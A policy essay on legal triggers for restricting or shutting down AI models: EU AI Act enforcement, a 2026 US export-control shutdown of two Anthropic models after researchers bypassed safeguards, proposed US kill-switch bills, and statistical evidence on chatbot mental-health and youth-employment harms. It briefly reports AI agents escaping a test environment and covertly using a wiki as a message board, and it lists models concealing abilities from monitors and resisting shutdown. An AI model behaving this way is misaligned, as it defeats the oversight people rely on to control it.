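Under Article 79, a national authority must evaluate an AI system when it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. Under the act's definition, which comes from EU product law, a system presents a risk if it has the potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended or foreseeable use. Potential harm is a much lower standard than likely harm, and 30 dangerous answers in 10,000 simulated conversations should easily be enough to open an evaluation.

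The authority can open a case because of danger, but it must find that the system breaks one of the act's rules before restricting it. It must then require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can provisionally ban the system from the national market, and other countries or the Commission can object.

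Article 82 covers systems that comply with every rule but are still dangerous. After evaluating such a system, the authority can require the company to remove the risk. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified. The power is valuable because legislators cannot foresee every way a system might fail, and a company should not be able to keep selling a dangerous product just because it followed an inadequate rule.

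Article 82, however, covers only high-risk systems. If a general chatbot gives medical advice but falls outside that category, its provider has few duties under the act to breach, and an authority that found the chatbot dangerous might be unable to use either article. The authority would then have to use the EU's general product safety rules or argue that the chatbot is a medical device. National authorities have had the powers in both articles since August 2026, but they will find few breaches involving high-risk systems until the postponed duties apply.

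### The Commission and general-purpose models

The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

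*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the European Commission's powers. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, so it has a much better chance than an American attorney general of finding out what happened.

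Read literally, Article 93 sets a looser condition for the harsher step of restricting or recalling a model than for demanding safeguards against a systemic risk. The Commission may demand safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk. For restricting or recalling a model, the article requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate".

European judges are unlikely to read it that way. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and the *Pfizer* judgment ruled out action based on a purely hypothetical risk. A recall would probably need stronger evidence than a demand for safeguards would, but not proof that the model had injured anyone. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with a company before demanding anything, and can make the company's commitments binding.

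The Commission publicly raised the possibility of a recall on 11 September, after a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mainly those it was not already in informal contact with.

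Cornelißen also reports that OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. If it was late, the Commission might be able to fine the company without showing that the agents had harmed anyone, though it would first have to establish that the episode was a serious incident.

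Officials are still writing some of the procedure. In November the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) commented on draft rules about access to case files, time limits and limitation periods. The Institute wanted stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. The draft covers the Commission's cases against AI systems (finished products), not its powers over general-purpose models, so it does not affect the conditions for a recall.

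### The triggers compared

The table leaves out the reporting duties. It includes two provisions that never took effect, because they show what legislators considered and rejected.

| Law | Harm | Probability | When the authority can act | Who decides | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as amended, penalties (vetoed) | Injury, property damage or a threat to public safety | Harm has occurred, or is an "imminent" risk | After harm or just before it | A judge, at the attorney general's request | A fine of up to 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for a repeat |
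| SB 1047 as amended, injunctions (vetoed) | Mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million | "Unreasonable risk" | Before harm | A judge, at the attorney general's request | An order to stop the violation |
| SB 53 (since January 2026) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material", but the state must prove a broken duty, not a danger | Before harm | A judge, at the attorney general's request | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
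| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 | Before harm | A judge, or the new office for missing disclosure statements | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing |
| EU Article 5, manipulation and exploitation (since February 2025) | Significant harm | Harm has occurred or is "reasonably likely" | Before or after harm | Mainly national authorities | A ban, and a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of revenue |
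| EU Article 79 (since August 2026) | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | "Potential" beyond what is acceptable, plus a breach of the act | Before or after harm | National authorities | Correction, withdrawal, recall or a provisional ban |
| EU Article 82 (since August 2026, but high-risk duties start later) | The same, or harm to other protected public interests | A risk that remains despite compliance | Before or after harm | National authorities, with review by the Commission | Any appropriate measure to remove the risk |
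| EU Article 93 (since August 2026) | Large-scale harm from a general-purpose model | "Serious and substantiated concern" for safeguards; "necessary and appropriate" for a recall | Before or after harm | The Commission | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

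## Government orders to shut down an AI model

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets an official take a model off the market because it is dangerous. In June 2026 the US government used export law to do so, and two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide for more than two weeks. Members of Congress, California officials and Anthropic have since proposed ways to write such a power into law. They disagree most about whether the government should have to prove its case before or after a model goes offline.

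### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected customers could use it. The model was very good at finding weaknesses in software, a skill that helps people attack computer systems as well as repair them. Fable's safeguards therefore blocked many questions about cybersecurity.

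*Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at Amazon got around those safeguards and obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including people living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because, it said, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

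On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed online, so most users could switch to a weaker one, but businesses had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's client guide, told companies to look for every internal tool that might send requests to the suspended models. After the order ended and Fable returned, users complained that its new safeguards blocked basic biology questions and restricted ordinary programming work.

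### What the government had to show

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials had described their evidence only orally. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing a safeguard.

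That first statement mentioned only the discovery of flaws. Roll Call reports that Anthropic later said the bypass also let Fable demonstrate how to exploit them, which is closer to what an attacker needs. Even so, more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated in an open letter, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an account by another law firm, Spencer Fane.

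The administration said it feared that hostile actors would bypass the safeguards and misuse the models. It had some reason to be cautious, because three days after the release nobody could be sure that a narrow bypass would stay narrow, and Anthropic had itself argued that an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if you keep describing your product as a munition.

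Anthropic replied that the government, a British state institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. It said no tester had found a universal bypass, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, and it doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow bypass. It argued that if a single narrow bypass justified a recall, nearly all new releases by the leading developers would stop. This was its best objection, because no current model could meet such a cannot-rule-out standard.

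Anthropic's point about other models is weaker than it looks. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument from the makers of lead additives. If several models are equally dangerous, the government could restrict them all. But it restricted only Anthropic's and never publicly explained why the others were safer.

The legal test did not require the government to explain its order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main export statute, lets the department restrict exports on national security grounds. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The act sets no minimum probability of harm. It also exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary court review that applies to the EPA and most other agencies, though a company can still challenge an order as unconstitutional.

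### Suspicion and export law

Much of what went wrong in June happened because the government used export law, and a sensible safety law would have avoided it. If Fable could help with a serious cyberattack, an American criminal could have misused it as easily as a foreign one. Yet the directive did not restrict Americans, but it stopped Anthropic's foreign engineers from using a model they might have helped fix. A safety regulator could have ordered the company to switch off Fable's help with cybersecurity and left the rest of the model running.

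Any law that lets officials act on suspicion would raise other difficulties. The government acted three days after the release, far faster than in the phenformin case. In response, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the bypass in more than 99% of cases, and a US government centre tested the filter and praised it. The company also promised to give federal authorities early access to future models and to help develop a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is.

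But the repair does not prove that the danger was serious. A company whose best product is offline will accept many conditions to get it back online, whether or not the product was dangerous. If other models could do the same things, repairing Fable alone removed little risk. The public evidence does not show whether the order was a false alarm, because one would expect no disaster whether the danger was imaginary or the government stopped it in time. Written reasons would at least have let outsiders judge whether officials' suspicion was reasonable when they acted.

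### The AI Kill Switch Act

In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, complained that the government had used a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. This slightly overstates the problem, because the partial return on 26 June was such an option, though officials had clearly improvised it. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their alternative on 23 July.

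U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would make large developers maintain the technical ability to slow down or shut off their models. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to do so after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
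- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which includes a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind of incident requires an injury or a loss. The bill falls between an actual-harm and a likely-harm standard, because something must already have gone wrong but nobody has to be hurt. Lieu describes the power as covering any model that "poses a catastrophic risk", which is much broader than the bill's text. The secretary could not have used the power against Fable in June, because a person bypassing a safeguard does not count unless it leads to one of the four incidents.

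The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu opens his case for the bill with the break-in at Hugging Face, but this exclusion could give OpenAI a loophole like SB 53's exception for tests. The government could answer that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped the test environment. A clearer bill would exempt only what stays inside that environment.

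The company would have to obey an order even while challenging it. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. It could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill requires the measure to be proportionate to the incident but sets no expiration date for an order.

### The FRONTIER Act

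Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a more elaborate system in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists their bill as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, and the power would cover models that a company is still developing or uses only internally.

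The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The company would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

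No court could review the provisional order until there was a final one, except to hear a constitutional claim. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar dispute under this bill could end before any judge looked at the evidence.

The bill would also have changed the argument about Fable. It excludes risks from information that people can already get from sources other than general-purpose AI models, so Anthropic could not have used that exclusion by arguing that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities. Anthropic might still have pointed to the main definition, which covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available".

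This bill addresses near misses more extensively than SB 53 does. A developer would have to report any loss of control or theft of a model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, whether or not anyone was hurt. Failing to report could cost up to $1 million a day. A near miss would not bring a fine by itself, but a large developer could also be fined for breaking its own safety framework, and that breach might well have caused the near miss. The bill does not define "loss of control", so companies and officials would probably disagree about what to report.

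### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, and the model would stay available in the meantime.

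In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) collected the main criticisms of the draft bill. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who check the company's models. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model online.

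Anthropic could answer that the judge would hardly overlook that harm, since the department's case would already be about it. But the instruction would still matter in a close case. A judge who thought a disaster fairly likely could cite the developer's losses as a reason to refuse the order, and would find no matching reason in the statute to grant it. Federal courts normally consider the hardships on both sides when deciding whether to issue an injunction.

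The critics were also right to worry about the evidence. Evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by the companies they examined. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the easiest audits. The department would have to prove a detailed case in court with help from evaluators who had a reason not to examine the companies closely.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He conceded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rest of his reply. Cimino defended a meaningful court test because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials might abuse it. He accepted that the test should not be so strict that nobody ever uses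 the power, and said it was probably time to reconsider the casualty and damage thresholds. He compared the proposed procedure to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces.

Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are limited in scale while mistakes with advanced AI might be permanent, so the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards. He also noted that workplace law is faster than Cimino's comparison suggests, because a judge can issue a temporary order lasting up to five days without notifying the employer. If Anthropic's draft included the same procedure, the government could take a model offline within hours and a judge would still see the evidence first. That would answer much of the criticism about speed, but not the criticism about deference.

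### California's report and the proposals compared

California published its own recommendations on 18 November, after Governor Newsom's September order. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) explains that companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, with court review afterwards. The recommendations also include mandatory independent testing and a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. Four outside experts advised on the recommendations, which only legislators can turn into law.

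Congress might override some state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the FRONTIER Act's limits on state law as aimed at statutes such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Those limits cover disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, so California's audit plans would be at risk, but a state's power to order a shutdown might survive. Anthropic's draft went further and would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

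The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage than the two House bills. It is only an outline, with no statutory wording on how much danger is enough or who has to prove it, so the table leaves it out. The table includes the June order for comparison.

| Order or proposal | Threshold | Evidence | Who decides | Is the model available meanwhile? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order (lifted) | None stated | A report of one bypass, which officials described orally | Commerce Department | No | Very limited |
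| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | A covered incident has occurred | A determination that it occurred | Secretary of homeland security | No, if the order is for a shutdown | Reconsideration within days, or the D.C. Circuit |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Imminent catastrophic risk | A preliminary determination, then written findings | Secretary of commerce | No, if the order is for a suspension | A hearing within weeks, then a court |
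| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A detailed case from the Commerce Department | A federal judge | Yes | The judge examines the case before any order |
| California's report (recommendation) | An emergency | Incident reports and independent testing | The state | No | A court, after the shutdown |

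### The fear of arbitrary shutdowns

Anthropic had particular reasons to distrust officials with this kind of power. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California later held that one version of that label was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, although an appeals court upheld another version. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the June directive was an attack on Anthropic or came from an extreme concern for national security.

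Officials can also abuse a shutdown power by threatening to use it. Bove cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and having the model offline for a few weeks at the wrong time could cost it a lot of money. An official who can threaten that loss may win concessions on matters unrelated to safety, and the public might never hear of the threat. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to shut a model down before any hearing, but he also takes this danger seriously.

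Arbitrary orders would harm more than the company that receives them. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the June directive would encourage Chinese-born researchers to leave American laboratories and make investors wary. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* adds that other countries would have more reason to build their own models. These harms depend on how unpredictable the power is, so clear conditions for using it would reduce them.

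The FRONTIER Act has several protections against abuse. The secretary would have to tell Congress about an order within three days and explain what would end it. A second provisional order against the same use of a model would require materially different facts. The Act is weaker on review, because the secretary who issued the order would also rule on the company's objection. A judge could instead review the evidence in the first week while the model stayed offline. This would reduce safety only slightly and make a politically motivated order much riskier for the official who signed it.

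The act is also meant to prevent a repeat of June. Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the act. But an official who claimed a smaller or less urgent threat to national security might still be able to use export law, which would provide fewer safeguards. Anthropic's draft may have had a similar gap. Stanciuc reports that it barred every other agency from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would leave export controls in place. If Cimino was right, the draft would not have protected Anthropic from an order like the one it had just faced.

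### What "imminent" has to mean

"Imminent" ordinarily means about to happen, which poorly describes the danger from an AI model because a model can have a dangerous ability for months before anyone uses it. Suppose a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and the chance of a successful attack with its help is 5% a year. The chance of an attack during a 45-day provisional order would be about 0.6%, too low to call imminent, but over ten years it would be about 40%.

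Waiting for better evidence of urgency might defeat the purpose of the order, because the last useful moment for a shutdown can come long before the injury. A terrorist may need the model only for a few weeks of advice and then spend a year obtaining materials. By the time the police discover the plot, the attack may be imminent, but shutting down the model will not take back the advice.

Older laws use the word "imminent" more flexibly, as the phenformin case showed. Under workplace law, for example, a danger is imminent if it could cause death or serious harm before the usual enforcement procedures can remove it. On this reading, officials may use the fast procedure only when a danger is imminent. They have to use the slow one for other dangers, which are still considered at a hearing.

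Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could punish a developer for breaking its reporting or auditing duties and get a court to enforce them. But the act lets the government suspend a model for being dangerous only through an emergency power, and has no slower procedure for restricting one. If a judge decided that a serious danger was not imminent, the government could not use the act to suspend the model. Whether a danger is imminent therefore matters far more under the act than under drug law.

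The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one may be a response to this problem. Read literally, it requires only that the risk exist now or soon, so the disaster itself could be years away. The terrorist's model would qualify as soon as it had the dangerous ability. A developer would object that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, since nearly every risk serious enough to justify an order already exists. The developer could also cite *Clapper*, in which the Supreme Court treated "certainly impending" as a demanding test. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating whether the risk or the disaster must be imminent.

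It would be better to have two procedures. An emergency order would apply when there is evidence that someone is about to misuse a model or that a developer is losing control of one. A slower order, issued after a hearing, would apply to a model that has a dangerous ability and inadequate safeguards, whether or not anyone can say when a disaster might happen. Cimino described Anthropic's aim in almost the same terms, saying the government should be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". Evaluators can test for both conditions before a release, but not for whether harm is imminent.

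## Harm visible only in statistics

Evaluators can test an AI model for a dangerous ability before its release, but they can hardly test whether a product will slightly raise the rate of a harm that is already common. An actual-harm standard works poorly for such diffuse harm, even when the total injury is large.

### An effect too small to detect

The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Suppose a chatbot raised that rate by 2% among its users, though no study has shown that any chatbot does this. If it had 1.2 billion users, about the number OpenAI reported having each week in September 2026, about 108,000 of them would die by suicide in a year anyway, and the chatbot would add roughly 2,200 deaths.

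To detect the increase, researchers could randomly give the chatbot to one group, withhold it from another and compare deaths after a year. A standard formula gives the number of people they need in each group:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the base rate and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p* at 0.00009 and *d* at 0.0000018, each group needs about 440 million people. Together the two groups would outnumber the population of Europe, and one group would have to avoid the chatbot for a year. In the other group, the chatbot would cause about 780 deaths before anyone could prove the link.

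The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so larger effects are far easier to detect. A product that doubled the risk for 24 million users would cause the same 2,200 deaths, but researchers could detect the effect with a few hundred thousand people in each group. An actual-harm standard therefore works much better for detecting a very dangerous product with few users than a slightly dangerous one with a billion, even if both kill the same number of people.

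### Why nobody can prove their own case

In an American civil suit, the claimant must show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. When the only evidence is statistical, courts often look at the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of injury among users divided by the rate among similar people who do not use the product. If the product is the only reason for the difference, its share of the users' injuries is:

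(RR − 1) / RR

At a relative risk of 2, half of the injuries would have happened anyway, so each victim has a 50% chance of being one of the extra cases. The chance exceeds 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. It held that families of children with limb defects had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

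At a relative risk of 1.02, the share is about 2%. If the families of all 110,000 users who died sued the chatbot's developer, each could show only a 2% chance that the chatbot caused the death. A court that dismissed every claim would decide about 98% of them correctly, but the developer would pay nothing for the roughly 2,200 deaths the chatbot caused. Claims with much stronger evidence can also fail under the rule. Even the relative risk of 1.92 that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx implies only a 48% chance that the drug caused a given patient's injury.

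Critics of the rule point out that it treats every victim as average. A product might be harmless to most people and very dangerous to a few, and a single relative risk does not show the difference. The formula also misses cases that the product brought forward but that would have happened eventually. Some courts therefore accept a relative risk below 2 if the claimant has other evidence, such as good reasons to rule out the usual causes.

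Chatbots often leave such evidence because developers keep records of conversations. A jury can learn more about a death from a transcript in which a chatbot encouraged the person to die than from any relative risk. But transcripts help only when the harm happens in the conversation. They would reveal little about a person who grew lonelier because he started asking a chatbot, instead of his colleagues, for help with his work.

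The ephedra ban showed that a regulator does not have to name the victims, but under an actual-harm standard it would still have to prove that the death rate had risen.

### Chatbots and mental health

To test whether ordinary use of AI makes people lonelier, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). The 14-day group became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and some reported asking other people for help during the break with tasks they would have given to a chatbot.

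Random assignment is a great strength of the trial, but the result is fragile. Participants knew which group they were in, so those who expected a break from AI to help them may have reported that it did. The p-value for loneliness was 0.03, meaning that if the break had no effect, about 3% of trials would show a difference at least this large. That is modest evidence when a trial measures several outcomes, although the results on socialising point the same way. The estimated effect was also larger two weeks after participants resumed using AI than during the break, which might be due to new social habits or to chance.

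In an earlier trial, in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or talked to it and what kind of conversation they had. Participants who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether using it was better or worse than using no chatbot.

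Some chatbots probably help. Researchers at Dartmouth gave Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, users with depression reported that their symptoms had fallen by 51% on average, a much larger improvement than among people on a waiting list. The result is weak evidence about ChatGPT, because staff monitored the conversations for safety and those on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing. But a general chatbot could plausibly prevent 2% of suicides among its users rather than add 2%, and a study would need as many people to detect that benefit as to detect the harm. A regulator that withdrew the chatbot on suspicion of harm might therefore increase suicides.

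Developers have far more data than any outside researcher, but the figures they publish mostly show how many users are in distress, not why. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares came to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. About 5% of American adults tell government surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal ones. Judging ChatGPT's effect would require knowing what happened to these people afterwards and how similar people fared without it.

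Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. A small share of a huge number of messages can still involve millions of people, so the risk is not trivial. The low figure also suggests that regulators who look only at companion apps could miss effects of everyday use like those in the deactivation trial.

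Surveys cover more people but cannot establish causes. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness had led people to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar level of use in 11 countries. Most young people with an AI companion said they found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives. That could be a sign of harm, or of teenagers finding somewhere to talk about things they would otherwise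 keep to themselves.

Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer*, another study of teenagers, reports almost the opposite pattern. The teenagers who did not use AI were the most isolated, with more loneliness, anxiety and sadness, while the largest group of frequent users had the strongest social lives. The non-users were also the poorest group. Poverty could easily explain both why they were isolated and why they did not use AI, just as loneliness could explain why people in Gallup's survey sought out an AI friend.

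This evidence would not satisfy an actual-harm standard for any serious injury. It might support a finding that heavy use is likely to make some people lonelier, but few safety statutes count loneliness as a harm.

### Young workers

The employment evidence has a different weakness. The change is big enough to see, but economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19%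 lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, which makes the harm very hard to trace to individuals. Even if AI caused the whole gap, a graduate whose applications fail cannot show that she would have got one of the missing jobs. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, points out that companies that blame AI for redundancies may not be telling the truth, since some use it as cover for other reasons.

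Several things besides AI could explain the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that an earlier version of the Stanford study had misdiagnosed the problem. The revised version acknowledges that exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home makes employers less keen to hire young people.

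Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. Employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. Controlling for remote work reduced this gap to 15 points, controlling for interest rates hardly changed it, and controlling for the share of workers with degrees reduced it to 9 points. With all three controls, the gap was 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

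That last estimate is not statistically significant, but its range of plausible values runs from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point gain, so the data are compatible with a serious effect or with none. The adjustment for education is also hard to interpret. It might remove a rival explanation, or it might remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of work that graduates do. The economists call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

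The paper's best evidence for AI's role is that young workers lost ground in occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them, but not consistently in those where people mainly work alongside it. A slow economy or high interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

French data show a similar fall in hiring, with less sign of lost jobs. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) combines hiring records with a survey of how firms use AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

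Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall in hiring at about 75,000 a year, but that is not a count of people out of work. It reports that departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. When fewer people leave, firms need fewer replacements, and a young person who already has a job may be safer while one looking for a first job is worse off.

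AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that in Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to generative AI fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones. The researchers compared young workers at the same employer, so the difference can't be explained by exposed occupations being concentrated in struggling companies. They attributed the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

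Statistics Canada was more sceptical. Its November 2026 study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which is a good reason not to blame AI for the whole decline. In France, hiring fell in unexposed jobs too, but it fell much further in exposed ones, and that difference still needs explaining.

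A decision-maker could reasonably conclude from the American and European evidence that AI has, more likely than not, reduced hiring of young people in some occupations. She could not say by how much, and she would have little basis for blaming any one company's model.

### Is a lost job opportunity the right kind of harm?

Even firm proof of lost work would not meet most of the triggers in existing law. Safety statutes cover death, illness and injury. The FTC's unfairness test covers injury to consumers, and a graduate who cannot find work as a translator is not a consumer of the translation software. California's SB 53 does not count lost work as a catastrophic risk.

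This gap makes sense because a dangerous drug injures people when something goes wrong, while AI that replaces a translator is doing what its customers pay for. Its use gives customers a cheaper translation but takes work from the translator. If that loss justified a restriction, officials could have used the same argument against spreadsheets and tractors. DG Trésor notes that new jobs made up for lost ones in earlier technological revolutions, and it favours helping firms adopt AI and helping workers change jobs.

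But the new jobs may not go to the people who lost the old ones. Economists found that Canadian men who graduated in recessions earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up. A young worker who can't get an entry-level job could suffer lasting harm, and she has no more control over the cause than someone who lives beside a polluted river.

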